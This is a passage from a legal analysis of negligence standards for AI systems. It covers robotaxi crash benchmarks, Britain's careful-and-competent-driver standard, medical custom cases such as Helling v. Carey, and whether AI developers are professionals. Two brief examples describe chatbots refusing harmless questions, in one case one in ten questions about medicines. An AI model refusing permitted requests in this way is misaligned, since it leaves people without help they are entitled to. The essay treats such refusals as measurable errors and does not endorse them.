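The benchmark also starts out much more lenient than his criticism of the human standard suggests. In the four American urban areas that Teoh and colleagues studied, people drove about 222 billion non-freeway miles between 2021 and 2024. The robotaxi company Waymo drove about 50 million miles without anyone at the wheel, or 0.02% as many. Adding Waymo's crashes and miles to the human figures leaves the combined rate unchanged at 4.06 crashes per million miles. For now, the benchmark is therefore the average human driver, including drunk drivers. In the invented example, it stays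 more lenient than a careful human driver until AI drives two-thirds of all miles.

Whether the test rewards "all and only" the systems that improve safety depends on what driving each system replaces. Suppose AI drives half the miles, so the benchmark is 2.5 injuries per million miles. The system at 3.0 fails, but if its passengers would otherwise have driven themselves at the average rate of 4, it prevents one injury per million miles, and liability might force it off the road. A system at 2.0 passes, but it adds one injury per million miles if its passengers would otherwise have taken robotaxis that cause 1. The claim holds if every new system replaces a representative sample of existing driving, which seems unlikely.

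A benchmark based on the average injury rate also gives odd results once AI does all the driving. If one company drove every mile, its own rate would be the benchmark, so it could never do worse than the benchmark, however many injuries it caused. If two companies split the miles equally and caused 0.9 and 1.1 injuries per million miles, only the second would be liable, and it would pay for every injury it caused, even though negligence law has never treated everyone below average as careless.

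### What a single rate leaves out

Human crash rates vary widely between cities. According to Waymo, which is owned by Google's parent company Alphabet, human drivers are involved in 1.95 injury crashes per million miles in Phoenix and 6.71 in San Francisco, on the kinds of street where its cars operate. The combined rate for all five of its areas is 3.77. If that were the benchmark, a system with a rate of 3 in Phoenix would pass even though its rate was about 50% higher than that of local drivers, while a system with a rate of 5 in San Francisco would fail despite having a lower rate than local drivers. Diamantis expects that states would probably pass the legislation and notes that they hold much of the crash data, but a statewide benchmark would not solve this problem, since the human rate in Los Angeles, in the same state as San Francisco, is 2.49.

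The comparison should also account for the severity of injuries. Suppose people cause 4 injuries per million miles, of which 0.02 are deaths, and an AI system causes 2, of which 0.05 are deaths. The AI system has half the injury rate but two and a half times the death rate. If a death counts for more than about 68 nonfatal injuries, the system does more harm than the people it replaces. Weighting each injury by its cost would account for severity, but it would bring back the argument over what an injury is worth.

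The same total can also fall unevenly on different groups. A system that cut all injuries from 4 to 3 per million miles but doubled pedestrian injuries from 0.5 to 1 would pass as long as AI drove less than a third of the miles. People inside cars would be safer, but pedestrians would be at greater risk. A separate benchmark for each group would reveal this, but each would rest on fewer crashes. Teoh and colleagues found that Waymo's rate of crashes with cyclists was 1.19 times the human rate, but that estimate rested on three crashes, and the true ratio could plausibly be anywhere from 0.38 to 3.69.

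Counting injuries misses many errors. A car that stops for shadows and a chatbot that refuses harmless questions may injure nobody, so they could have very high false alarm rates and still pass a test based on injuries. Where both kinds of error are harmful, comparing the system with people or other systems can't settle the tradeoff without a break-even ratio, which is the number of errors of one kind that are as bad as one error of the other. If a program missed 10 fewer cancers than the average reader in the British breast-screening study but raised 66 more false alarms, it would be better than the reader only if a missed cancer were more than 6.6 times as bad as a false alarm.

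It may be unclear who engages in "the same type of conduct" as an AI system. When a teenager tells a chatbot about suicidal thoughts, the comparison could be with a therapist, a friend or a search engine. A friend's error rate would be hard to establish because nobody records how often friends give bad advice.

For these reasons, courts would do better to compare an AI system with people and with other AI systems separately than to average the two. If the system does worse than a careful person at the same task in the same conditions, the defendant has a lot to explain. A system that does better may still lack a cheap safeguard that its rivals use, and the rivals' records are then good evidence of what the safeguard would have achieved. The court still has to ask what the safeguard would have cost, as the Hand formula requires. Where a person supervises the software, as the driver was meant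 to in *Benavides v. Tesla*, a lawsuit over a fatal crash, the court has to assess their combined performance, as the Swedish screening trial did.

### Britain's careful and competent driver

Parliament chose a human comparator in the Automated Vehicles Act 2024. The Act requires the transport secretary to prepare a statement of safety principles and use it to decide whether a vehicle can drive itself safely enough for public roads. The principles must aim to make self-driving vehicles at least as safe as "careful and competent human drivers", and to make roads in Great Britain safer than they would be without these vehicles. The statement guides authorisation and yearly monitoring of the vehicles, so it does not set the standard of care for a negligence claim. But negligence claims involve the same choice of comparator, and the government has had to defend its choice in public.

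"Careful and competent" is already the legal benchmark for human driving, according to the Department for Transport's *Public perceptions on the safety of automated vehicles* (2026). The bodies that review the law for England and Wales and for Scotland, the Law Commissions, considered it as one of three options for driverless cars, which the UK government's *Automated vehicles* (2026), a consultation on the draft principles, sets out:

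- as safe as a competent and careful human driver
- as safe as a human driver who does not cause a fault accident
- overall, safer than the average human driver

The second option is the most demanding, because even careful drivers occasionally cause an accident. The third is the average human from the table. Everyone who responded to the Law Commissions agreed that self-driving vehicles should be safer than human drivers in general, but they disagreed about everything beyond that. The Commissions' 2022 report left the choice to ministers and recommended that the transport secretary have a duty to publish a standard.

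Later that year, the UK government (2022) proposed the first option, saying that a competent and careful driver is safer than the average one. Of the respondents, 56% agreed and 39% did not. Some wanted a higher standard, while others doubted that the vehicles could meet even this one. In its response to the *Self-driving vehicle safety ambition consultation*, the government kept the standard, which went into the Bill.

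The Act allows for principles that aim higher, since it says "equivalent to, or higher than". In June 2026 the UK government nevertheless proposed to stop at "equivalent". It gave four main reasons:

- Nobody has defined or found a way to measure a standard above careful and competent.
- Many of the behaviours that people suggested for a higher standard, when asked in 2025, were the same as those they suggested for this one.
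- A draft United Nations vehicle regulation, expected to take effect in early 2027 if adopted, uses the competent and careful driver too, so a higher British standard would impose extra requirements on developers.
- Those requirements would slow authorisation, and with it the expected fall in crashes.

The last reason is the strongest. If a system causes 1.9 injuries per million miles and replaces drivers who cause 4, delaying it leads to about two more injuries for every million miles people drive in its place. Waymo cites a RAND Corporation study that similarly found that releasing a slightly better system early could prevent more harm than waiting years for a much better one. This supports letting the first vehicles onto the road early, but it does not explain why the standard should stay the same after rivals have reached 0.5. The yearly monitoring might not flag a system that remains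 at 1.9 either, because that system still makes the roads safer than human drivers alone would. A standard that tightened on a published timetable would avoid both the delay and the stagnation, though developers would presumably object to the uncertainty.

Opponents of the proposal made some of these points. They thought the standard was too low given what the technology can do. One piece of research that the government cites found that a higher standard could significantly increase public support. But another respondent worried that very cautious vehicles might provoke people around them to drive aggressively.

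EU law has no separate equivalent of the Act. The law firm CMS explains that the EU handles automated driving within its existing vehicle approval system, with an emphasis on safety outcomes and conformity with technical requirements.

### Behaviours instead of crash counts

The UK government also had to decide how to tell whether a vehicle meets the standard. Some people suggested a numerical test, such as a set percentage fewer collisions than human drivers, or performance equal to the safest few per cent of them. The government rejected this for now. Britain has no large self-driving fleet, and the trials will be too small to produce statistically significant results for some years. Safety varies between types of road, local data are patchy, and some police forces have had trouble recording collisions reliably. The minister also has to decide before the vehicle has driven enough miles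 to produce the crash figures.

The draft principles instead describe how a vehicle should behave. There are ten:

1. Follow traffic law and the Highway Code, the official guide to road rules.
2. Keep control of the vehicle at all times.
3. Predict, detect and respond to hazards proactively.
4. Adapt to road and weather conditions.
5. Behave predictably.
6. Improve road safety for all.
7. Interact safely with all road users, particularly the vulnerable.
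8. Interact safely with emergency services.
9. Drive autonomously only within the limits of the design.
10. Take account of the territory where the vehicle will operate.

The sixth principle includes avoiding "any disproportionate increase in risk to any group of road users", so a system that made passengers safer by endangering pedestrians could violate it even with an excellent overall record. The wording leaves room for a proportionate increase, but the draft does not say how large that could be. The tenth principle requires comparisons with human drivers to use data from comparable places and circumstances, and from drivers who are sufficiently representative of unimpaired, undistracted and law-abiding British drivers.

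Ordinary people find it easier to discuss driving behaviour than crash rates. Participants in six public workshops held by the government readily described careful driving as anticipating hazards and choosing a sensible speed, among other things. One suggested the advanced driving exam as a benchmark, and others liked the idea. The Dutch vehicle authority is considering a tougher benchmark for automated lane-keeping, which would define a careful and competent driver as someone good enough to enter the training programme for driving examiners.

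A driving test works for people partly because human skills tend to go together. Someone who handles a roundabout well will probably not mistake a shadow for a lorry. An AI system may pass every scenario in the test and then fail in a way no examiner thought of, as Cruise's robotaxi did with the pedestrian. The government accepts that self-driving vehicles may bring different risks from human drivers, yet it assumes that a fleet will be safe if each vehicle behaves carefully. Crash counts are the natural way to check that assumption, so the yearly monitoring will need them, even if authorisation has to come before they are available.

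### What Waymo's record shows

By the end of June 2026, Waymo had driven 271.3 million miles with no human driver in the car, mostly in Phoenix, the San Francisco Bay Area and Los Angeles, with smaller fleets in Austin and Atlanta. *Waymo affirme avoir évité 841 blessures en 271 millions de miles parcourus* (Loupia, 2026) reported on the company's latest safety figures in late September. The figures compare Waymo's driving over those miles with what average human drivers would have done over the same distance in the same areas.

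| Type of crash | Reduction compared with average human driver | Fewer crashes |
|---|---|---|
| Any injury | 82% | 841 |
| Serious injury or death | 95% | 55 |
| Airbag deployment in any vehicle | 82% | 357 |
| Pedestrian injured | 93% | 87 |
| Cyclist injured | 86% | 56 |
| Motorcyclist injured | 82% | 36 |

These gains are very large, and the cyclist figures are far more reassuring than the three crashes in the earlier study. The injury comparison depends on an estimate that people fail to report 32% of injury crashes to the police. Without correcting for this, the reduction in injury crashes would still be about 74%.

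Teoh and colleagues at the IIHS, the insurance industry's road-safety institute, reached a similar result using a different method. They read the reports that companies must file about self-driving crashes and kept those that a reasonable person would have reported to the police. Through 2024, Waymo's driverless cars had 1.28 such crashes per million miles, 68% fewer than the 4.06 for human drivers. The institute's president described the cars as safer than human drivers "on a limited scale" in IIHS's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026).

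The two analyses differ on where Waymo does best. Waymo's own figures for injury crashes show the biggest improvement over human drivers in San Francisco, at 90%. Streetsblog USA's *Report Waymo surpasses the way too low human driver safety bar* (2026) breaks down the IIHS figures for crashes of any severity by city, and in those San Francisco has the smallest improvement, at 35%, compared with 76% in Phoenix. Differences in police reporting may explain part of the gap. The two studies also cover different years and use different city boundaries. In a lawsuit, experts hired by opposing sides could honestly give different figures for how Waymo compares with human drivers.

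Neither dataset includes freeways, and Waymo's cities get little or no snow. The figures count crashes regardless of fault. Nearly half of the Waymo cars in the IIHS crashes were empty, so there were fewer people to injure, but that cannot explain the similar fall in airbag deployments. Other companies publish little or nothing about their mileage, so nobody can calculate the average AI rate that Diamantis's benchmark requires.

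The biggest gap in the evidence concerns deaths. Waymo does not report them separately because it has not driven enough miles for a statistically significant comparison. In the IIHS data, human drivers were involved in about one fatal crash every 45 million miles, and Waymo had none in 50 million. A fleet as deadly as human drivers would have had about a one-in-three chance of having no fatal crashes over that distance.

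This record does not show whether the system would satisfy the British standard, because the comparison group is all human drivers. Teoh and colleagues warn that a lower crash rate than theirs does not make a fleet "safe", since the human figure includes impaired, distracted and aggressive driving. In the invented example, a system at 3.0 does much better than the average driver but is still 50% worse than a careful one. Waymo cannot calculate a real crash rate for careful drivers, because nobody records how many miles people drive sober and attentive. It does compare its software with a model of an unimpaired driver who is looking at the danger, but it does so to assess how well the software avoids collisions, not to produce a crash rate.

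Waymo's lead over the average driver is large enough to make up for much of this. Its injury crash rate is about 18% of the average driver's, so careful drivers would do better only if their rate were even lower. That seems unlikely, because the figures include crashes in which someone else hits a careful driver. Waymo's cars probably have a lower injury crash rate than careful drivers on city streets in good weather. A company whose rate was only 20% below the average could not make the same argument.

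Even Waymo's lead does not show that its cars drive carefully in every respect. In the IIHS study, they rear-ended other vehicles 91% less often than human drivers did, but other vehicles rear-ended them only 40% less often, a difference that could be due to chance. The drivers behind them may have been inattentive, or the cars may sometimes brake when a following driver would not expect it, which would count against them under the principle on predictability. An overall crash rate does not show which explanation is right. Waymo says that these figures are not meant to establish a "reasonable level of safety", and that it relies on a separate safety case before each release.

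### After the consultation closed

The British consultation ended on 9 September 2026. The next day, the industry body ITS UK published its *Response to the Consultation on Automated Vehicles* (2026). It supports the draft principles but asks for clear definitions, objective metrics and practical requirements for evidence, which the government had found the hardest parts to supply.

The London Assembly Transport Committee's *Who's driving the future of autonomous transport in London?* (2026), published in October, is more sceptical. Companies have been testing vehicles in London and aim to launch passenger services before the end of the year, but the government cannot permit these services without the consent of the city's transport authority. The committee heard about vehicles hesitating and making unexpected manoeuvres, and it was not convinced that safety results from American cities would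 apply to London's complex roads. The draft's tenth principle supports that caution, because drivers in Phoenix include drunk drivers and are not a fair sample of careful drivers in London.

The government does not appear to have published a response to the consultation by early December 2026. Lightwood (2026), in *New consultation on draft statutory statement of safety principles for automated vehicles*, told Parliament that it would be asked to approve the final statement in 2027. He also said that ministers might use the principles to decide whether to investigate an incident and what penalty to impose. The careful and competent driver standard would then apply to judgements about particular crashes as well as to authorisation. CMS expects the full system to be running in the second half of 2027.

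## When does professional practice set the standard of care?

Courts mostly let doctors, lawyers and a few other professionals set their own standard of care. When a court compares a driverless car with careful drivers, by contrast, it decides for itself what a careful driver would have done. The professional standard covers a radiologist who uses diagnostic software, and some scholars have asked whether it should also cover the engineers who build the software. If it did, the acceptable number of missed cancers would depend mainly on how many misses other engineers accept.

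### Radios on tugboats

For ordinary businesses, common practice is evidence of reasonable care but not a defence. The leading American case is the Second Circuit's *The T.J. Hooper* (1932), which Judge Hand decided fifteen years before *Carroll Towing*. In March 1928 two tugs were each towing three coal barges from Virginia to New York when a gale off New Jersey sank the last barge in each tow. Four other tows had already sheltered behind the Delaware Breakwater, partly because of that morning's radio forecast. A more worrying forecast went out that evening, before the two tugs had passed the breakwater, but neither tug received it because their owner had supplied no radio receivers and the masters' private sets were not working.

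Only one company on the coast fitted its tugs with radio receivers. Hand still held the tugs in the case liable, because a whole trade "may have unduly lagged in the adoption of new and available devices" and courts must in the end say what care requires. A receiver cost little, worked fairly reliably and let the crew learn of dangers they could not have learned about otherwise. Hand's famous remark went further than was necessary to decide the case, since he also found that the trade had no custom about radios. Some tugs carried them and some did not, and he thought a court could at least say that the tugs that carried them were right.

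A robotaxi company therefore cannot excuse a missing safeguard by showing that its rivals lack it too. If even one rival has it, the claimant can cite this as evidence that the safeguard was available and worth having.

### What a responsible body of doctors accepts

English courts give doctors more latitude. A doctor is not negligent if a responsible body of medical opinion accepts the practice as proper, even if other doctors would have done something else. *Medical negligence in the age of statistically superior AI* (Berz, 2026) traces this rule to *Bolam v Friern Hospital Management Committee* (1957). In that case, a patient received electroconvulsive therapy without relaxant drugs or physical restraint, and the convulsions injured him severely. Doctors at the time differed about both precautions, and the hospital won under this rule.

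The responsible body can be very small. Anderson and colleagues, in the radiology journal *BJR Open*, describe a 1995 judgment in which the court accepted 11 surgeons out of 1,000 as a responsible body.

*Bolam* would change the result in the earlier example of 10,000 brain scans. Setting A missed 20 bleeds and setting B missed 10, and the Hand formula required B if a false alarm cost $200. Under *Bolam*, if one respectable group of radiologists uses A and another uses B, neither group is negligent, and the ten patients whose bleeds only B would have caught have no claim.

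In *Bolitho v City and Hackney HA* (1997), the House of Lords added that the accepted practice must have a logical basis. A child had died after doctors did not put a tube into his airway. The doctors' side won again because the experts who defended that choice had sensible reasons. But Lord Browne-Wilkinson said that where a practice involves risks and benefits, the experts' opinion is reasonable only if they have weighed them. Berz concludes that the professional standard applies the usual balance of risks and precautions in fields where a judge cannot do it alone.

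*Bolitho* could help the ten patients if the radiologists who prefer A have never counted what A misses. If they have counted, and prefer A because false alarms harm patients, their opinion may be logical. The test is most useful against people who have not thought about the tradeoff. English judges sometimes use it. In *Marriott v West Midlands HA* (1999), a family doctor lost after failing to send a man with a head injury back to hospital, because even a small chance of a serious brain injury made that decision indefensible.

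### Custom in American malpractice law

American courts traditionally went further in the doctors' favour by treating the profession's customary practice as the standard of care in malpractice cases, which are negligence claims against professionals. A doctor who followed customary practice could not be negligent. Peizer (1975), in *Physicians and Surgeons*, gives the usual justification that lay jurors cannot judge technical decisions and may be swayed by a terrible result. Many states also protect a doctor who follows a respectable minority of the profession.

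Peizer describes two exceptions. A jury could reject a custom that other doctors testified was inadequate, and it could use common sense when the carelessness was obvious. For example, surgeons who left a sponge inside a patient could not escape liability by proving that surgeons customarily relied on nurses to count the sponges.

The American Law Institute, a private body whose summaries of the law often influence judges, approved a restatement of medical malpractice law in 2024. According to epocrates' *Malpractice a new legal standard for medical negligence*, the new standard is reasonable medical care. Prevailing practice still counts, but a jury may set that practice aside if it falls short of modern standards. This changes medical custom from a near-complete defence into strong evidence, which is much closer to the rule for tugboats. But a restatement has no force until a state's courts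 adopt it, and it cannot override a state statute.

The restatement also requires competence rather than average skill. Older American opinions often referred to the average practitioner, a standard that, taken literally, would make roughly half of all doctors negligent.

### A glaucoma test at 32

*Helling v. Carey* (1974), from the Supreme Court of Washington, is the best-known American decision to overrule a medical custom. Barbara Helling first saw two eye specialists, Thomas Carey and Robert Laughlin, in 1959 for short-sightedness, and they fitted her with contact lenses. She came back ten times over the next nine years, and they blamed her later symptoms on the lenses. On the last of those visits, in October 1968, Carey measured her eye pressure for the first time and found glaucoma. In this disease, rising pressure damages the optic nerve, usually with few symptoms until the damage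 is permanent. Helling, then 32, had lost almost all her peripheral vision, and Carey thought she had probably had the disease for ten years or more.

Experts for both sides agreed that the profession did not require routine pressure tests for patients under 40, unless their symptoms suggested glaucoma. Carey said this was because the disease affected 2 or 3% of people over 40 but only about one in 25,000 younger people. The jury found for the doctors, and the state's Court of Appeals upheld the verdict.

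The Supreme Court reversed. Judge Hunter, writing for six of the nine judges, quoted Hand's opinion in *The T.J. Hooper* and held that the doctors had been negligent as a matter of law. He described the pressure test as simple, harmless and relatively inexpensive, and set it against the "grave and devastating result" of the disease. He reasoned that a patient under 40 was entitled to the same protection as an older one, however rare her condition. The court sent the case back only for a jury to decide how much the doctors should pay.

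Judge Utter and two colleagues agreed with the result but were uneasy about calling the doctors careless, because the doctors had taken every precaution their profession customarily prescribed. Utter thought the court was really choosing who should bear the loss, and that this came close to strict liability.

### Counting the healthy eyes

The age limit of 40 was a decision threshold. Ophthalmologists tested older patients, whose chance of glaucoma was about 2 or 3%, but tested younger patients, whose chance was 0.004%, only if they had symptoms. The court lowered the threshold by a factor of at least 500 without asking what would happen to the additional patients tested.

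Most of them would have healthy eyes, and some would test positive. Hunter treated the test as settling the matter without any judgement. Utter called the results "definitive" at one point, but also wrote that an abnormally high pressure requires other tests to confirm or rule out glaucoma. A fair account of the burden has to include those follow-up tests.

The next table uses invented costs of $5 for a pressure test and $200 for each false alarm, including the patient's time and worry. It assumes that the test catches every case and that one in 40 older patients has the disease.

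| Healthy patients who test positive | False alarms per case found, under 40 | Cost per case found, under 40 | Cost per case found, over 40 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | $125,000 | $200 |
| 2% | 500 | $225,000 | about $360 |
| 8% | 2,000 | $525,000 | about $820 |

If saving a young woman's sight is worth $1,000,000, routine testing is worthwhile in every row, and *Helling* reached the right result. But the margin is thin by medical standards. If false alarms cost $1,000 each, because some patients take eye drops for years for a disease they do not have, the figure in the bottom row for patients under 40 rises to $2,125,000, and testing is no longer worthwhile. A single test at 20 also would not protect a patient until 40. According to Utter's opinion, permanent damage follows detectable pressure by five to ten years, so patients would need several tests, each of which could produce a false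 alarm.

The court had none of these numbers. It knew how rare the disease was but dismissed the point, even though rarity determines how many healthy people doctors must test to find one who is ill. The argument that one patient deserves the same protection as everyone else would justify any cheap test for any terrible disease. If a patient takes a hundred such tests, each independently wrong 2% of the time, the chance of at least one false alarm is 87%.

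Washington's legislature responded within about a year with a 1975 statute that required patients to prove that a doctor had failed to use the skill, care and learning "possessed by other persons in the same profession". Peizer reports that the statute was meant to nullify *Helling*, and thought that it had largely calmed doctors' fears. But in *Gates v. Jensen* (1979), another glaucoma case, the Supreme Court of Washington held that the *Helling* rule had survived the statute, because doctors can possess skills that they do not customarily use. Elsewhere in the United States, *Helling* remained an exception. The recent restatement allows other courts to question a medical custom too, but a jury that does so will normally have heard experts on both sides, one of whom can explain the false alarms.

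### When a professional follows the software, or doesn't

The UK Jurisdiction Taskforce applied the English rules to AI in its July 2026 legal statement. Courts don't have to follow the statement, but the law firm Mills & Reeve expects it to be highly influential. The taskforce treats AI as one more tool that professionals use, and asks whether a reasonable body of the profession would have used it in the same way.

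Legal Futures' *Lawyers “could be negligent” for failing to use AI* quotes examples of poor AI use, such as failing to investigate a new system from an untested supplier or failing to make sure that someone has tested it for the task. A professional who does not oversee the system's output "is likely to be found negligent". Professionals must also be able to explain to clients, at least in broad terms, how the system works. Mandagere (2026), in *You could be liable for not using AI*, adds that telling a client about the AI does not excuse using it carelessly.

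Oversight is a sensible requirement for a lawyer whose chatbot may invent a case, but it is harder to apply when the software is more accurate than the person checking it, as Clyde & Co also notes. Suppose the brain-scan software estimates a 2% chance of a bleed and the hospital's threshold is 0.2%. To dismiss the flag, a radiologist needs a reason to think a bleed is at least ten times less likely than the software estimates. A normal-looking scan might be reason enough, unless the suspected bleed is of a kind that people overlook and software catches.

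Berz argues that better average accuracy does not by itself oblige a doctor to use AI or defer to it. The legal standard depends on what a human decision-maker could reasonably understand and act on, and good overall results may hide systematic harm to minority groups. She would recognise a duty only if an institution has validated and endorsed the tool and doctors receive enough information to judge both the tool and its individual outputs.

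She is right to demand validation. The Swiss mammography study found that one threshold worked badly across three makes of machine, so a hospital cannot assume that published accuracy will hold for its own patients. Her demand for an explanation of each output is less convincing. Doctors prescribe some drugs whose mechanism nobody fully understands, because trials show that they work. If a hospital has measured the software's errors on many patients like the one being examined, those figures may be a better reason to trust a flag than any explanation of it.

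A record of the doctor's reasons will matter whichever way the doctor decides. Clyde & Co advises clinicians who consult a chatbot to write down what they asked, how the answer applied to the patient and why they agreed with it. This advice seems even more useful for a doctor who overrides a warning. Berz notes that judges often rely on clinical guidelines and may infer negligence from an unexplained departure from them.

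For now, the professional standard favours doctors who keep to customary care. An American doctor who gives the usual treatment is probably safe from liability even if the software correctly recommended an unusual one, but would probably be liable for following an incorrect recommendation to depart from custom. A cautious doctor will therefore use AI mainly to confirm what the profession already does, which wastes much of the software's value if it is right more often than customary care.

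### Can it be negligent not to use AI?

The taskforce thinks so. It would ask whether a reasonable professional of similar rank or specialism should have used AI in that situation. Browne Jacobson's *Why professionals who ignore AI risk a negligence claim* gives the taskforce's three examples:

- A radiologist does not use a system that is extremely effective at finding tumours and available at a reasonable cost.
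- An auditor does not use AI to look for fraud among so many similar transactions that people could not review them individually.
- A solicitor does not advise a client to consider AI-assisted software for reviewing a large volume of documents.

Sir Geoffrey Vos, the senior judge who chairs the taskforce, makes a similar point about skin cancer in the Courts and Tribunals Judiciary's *Speech by the Master of the Rolls*. He said doctors might be liable for using a diagnostic tool wrongly or for not using it at all. A&O Shearman is more doubtful in *AI liability*, because professionals normally choose which suitable tool to use. The firm reads the radiologist example as covering tools that could make a major difference to the outcome.

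That example mentions the software's benefit and price but leaves out false alarms, as *Helling* did with the pressure test. Software can be extremely effective at finding tumours simply by flagging nearly everyone. A claimant would do better to rely on something like the Swedish screening trial, in which AI support caught more cancers without raising the rate of false alarms.

Even with that evidence, the patient may lose. The taskforce would look to professional guidance and expert evidence about what competent people in the field do. If most radiologists have not yet adopted the software, a responsible body of opinion supports the defendant, and the patient must show under *Bolitho* that not using it was illogical. One hospital with good software will probably not be enough in England, although in *The T.J. Hooper* one shipping line with radios was enough to show that the others were too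 slack. The defence should weaken as the software spreads, because the taskforce accepts that reasonable skill changes over time.

### Are AI developers professionals?

A developer would have much to gain from the protection that doctors enjoy. Choi (2024), in *AI Malpractice*, asks whether developers should get it. Degrees, licences and ethical codes do not answer the question, in his view, since doctors had their own standard of care long before medicine had its modern institutions. He argues that the law should treat an occupation as a profession if it meets three conditions:

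- The work depends on subjective judgement because the field is an inexact art.
- Those judgements carry a high risk of bad outcomes.
- The occupation performs a vital service to society.

Building an AI model partly meets the condition about judgement. Developers choose a learning algorithm, its hyperparameters (settings fixed before training starts), and which data to collect and keep, often by trial and error. But much of the remaining work is routine or follows established mathematics, and developers often reuse other people's choices. Choi expects experts on modern AI to agree on more of their methods than conventional programmers do, which would reduce the need to defer to anyone's judgement.

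He finds it easier to say that bad outcomes are unavoidable, because even competent developers build models that sometimes cause harm. On the last condition, he wrote in 2024 that AI had not yet become essential in the way conventional software had. If liability discouraged some AI companies, society would lose less than if it discouraged doctors from treating patients.

Choi therefore favours strict liability for now. Once AI is an ordinary part of life, he would apply the professional standard where experts cannot agree and the work needs discretion, and ordinary reasonable care where they can agree on a baseline.

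His argument about essential services has probably become outdated fastest. If a radiologist can be negligent for not using AI, at least some AI is becoming hard to do without. But that does not make its developers professionals. Hospitals also need X-ray machines, and nobody judges the manufacturers by the standard for doctors. Courts defer to doctors because each patient needs an individual decision under pressure, whereas a developer can test a model for months and sell the same version to thousands of customers.

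The English taskforce leaves developers with a different kind of protection. Mandagere reports that courts may look at a developer's training data and how the developer tested the system, with industry guidance as a "useful yardstick". A claim may fail if a reasonable programmer would have found the failure difficult to predict. That defence depends on what the developer could have known, so a court does not have to accept whatever other developers do.

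### Sharma's case for a licence

Another law professor, Chinmayi Sharma, proposes making AI engineering a profession. Engineers would need standardised training and a licence to build commercial AI products. They would have to follow technical and ethical rules written by the profession, and a tribunal of their peers could take away their livelihood if they fell below a minimum standard.

Sharma's main example is the rush to build medical AI during the COVID-19 pandemic. Developers produced hundreds of tools within months, some in under four weeks, and reviewers found basic errors in how they were trained and tested. None was ready for patients, but hospitals were already using some. Sharma thinks licensed engineers would have hesitated to sell such tools, and that the risk of losing a licence would give them a reason to refuse when an employer told them to hurry.

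Choi's main doubt about applying a professional standard is that the field is young and has few agreed rules. Sharma uses this doubt to support her proposal, arguing that a profession is the way to create those rules. Medicine, law and accounting all have institutions that turn experience into enforceable practice.

Licensing engineers would improve the source of the custom, since people with a duty to the public would write the rules, but it would not guarantee good rules. The ophthalmologists in *Helling* belonged to a mature, licensed profession, and their age limit still did not protect Helling. Licensing engineers also would not cover the executives who decide when to release a product and how much testing to pay for, or the hospital that may choose the final threshold. Sharma acknowledges that professions can also restrict competition. Licensing might be worthwhile despite these limits,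 but courts would still need a standard for the company.

### Before practice settles

As long as developers disagree about good practice, a custom-based standard protects every group that counts as responsible. Suppose one group of developers sets its chatbots to refuse one in a hundred harmless questions about medicines, and another lets its chatbots refuse one in ten so that they answer fewer people at risk of self-harm. An English court that applied *Bolam* to both groups could find that neither was negligent. That may be fair if both have measured the same errors and disagree about how much each kind matters. It is much harder to defend if one group has never measured them. If 11 surgeons in 1,000 can be a responsible body, a very small group of developers might also qualify.

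Customs that form early can also be too weak. Rebecca Crootof, reviewing Choi's article for the online journal Jotwell, imagines a lawsuit against OpenAI over harmful output from ChatGPT. OpenAI described many of the risks of such output in a March 2023 document, so a jury applying ordinary reasonable care could decide that the company did too little about them or released the product too widely. Under a professional standard, OpenAI could reply that it did more than most similar companies, and that might be enough to win because there is no established norm of responsible release.

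A weak custom can also discourage better practice. Berz notes that if custom alone defines reasonable care, an innovator risks liability whenever a new method causes harm, even if it is safer on average, while those who keep to the old method avoid liability. A developer that replaced a common safeguard with a better one could be sued over harm to the few people the old one would have protected.

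Judges choose between the two standards, and Crootof warns that an early precedent would be difficult to undo. She also suggests that judges could apply different standards to different parts of a developer's work. Courts already do this to some extent in medicine, where a pharmacist who accidentally fills a prescription with the wrong drug may face the ordinary standard. For AI, a court could give weight to expert opinion on which learning algorithm was suitable, but apply the ordinary standard to the decision to release a model or the choice of a threshold. Those decisions involve other people's safety as much as technical skill, and the company usually has time to count the model's errors before deciding.

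## Can statutes and technical standards fix the standard in advance?

A company that has counted its model's errors would like to know, before release, how many a court will accept. Courts decide this only after someone has been harmed, but a legislature or standards committee could decide it earlier by writing a rule. For example, statutes require headlights after dark, so drivers do not have to guess whether a jury would expect them. But a written rule may be wrong, and who bears the resulting loss depends on how courts use the rule.

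### Four uses of a written rule

Under the American doctrine of negligence per se, violating a safety statute proves breach. In *Martin v. Herzog* (1920), New York's highest court applied it to a man who had driven his buggy at night without lights. Hurwitz and Lu (2026), in *An Initial Assessment of Standards in Technology Tort Litigation*, explain that the doctrine applies only if the legislature meant to protect people like the claimant from the kind of harm that occurred. In *Brown v. Shyne* (1926), a man who practised medicine without a licence injured a patient, but the missing licence did not prove that he had treated her carelessly. Courts also excuse some violations. *Tedla v. Ellman* (1939) held that pedestrians could walk on the wrong side of a road when the correct side was more dangerous. Obeying a statute, on the other hand, does not prove reasonable care. (English law has no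 equivalent doctrine. A claimant there needs a separate claim for breach of statutory duty, which exists only where Parliament intended it.)

A written rule can also serve as evidence, which the judge or jury weighs with the other evidence. American courts usually treat private engineering standards this way, and English courts do the same with the Highway Code.

A presumption of reasonable care helps the defendant more. Texas law presumes that a carmaker is not liable for a design that met the relevant federal safety standards. The claimant can still win by proving that a standard was inadequate to protect the public, as the state's supreme court confirmed in *Toyota v. Reavis* (2021).

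A safe harbour protects a company that followed the rule even if the rule was inadequate. Michigan gave drug makers this protection for federally approved drugs, with narrow exceptions, and its supreme court upheld the law in *Taylor v. SmithKline Beecham* (2003). The legislature repealed the law in 2023.

Suppose a rule allows the software in the earlier brain-scan example to miss at most 10% of bleeds. That rule would be too lax, because the hospital could use setting A, which missed 20 of 200 bleeds, even though reasonable care required B when each false alarm cost $200. A 4% limit would be too strict, because it would rule out B, which missed 5%, and force the hospital to use C, where the extra false alarms cost more than the avoided misses were worth.

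| Use of the rule | Hospital at A, limit of 10% (too lax) | Hospital at B, limit of 4% (too strict) |
|---|---|---|
| Negligence per se | The ten patients B would have caught can still win | The hospital is in breach and pays the two patients C would have caught |
| Evidence | The jury hears that the hospital complied but can still find a breach | The jury hears about the violation but can still find reasonable care |
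| Presumption | The ten patients must prove that the limit is inadequate | The hospital gets no presumption and defends its choice in the ordinary way |
| Safe harbour | The ten patients recover nothing | The hospital gets no protection and defends its choice in the ordinary way |

A safe harbour therefore makes patients bear the whole risk of a lax rule, while negligence per se makes the hospital bear the risk of a strict one. Treating the rule as evidence spreads the risk, but neither side can then predict the result. A strict safe harbour can also hurt patients, because the hospital might move from B to C for the legal protection and give another 1,764 healthy patients a false alarm.

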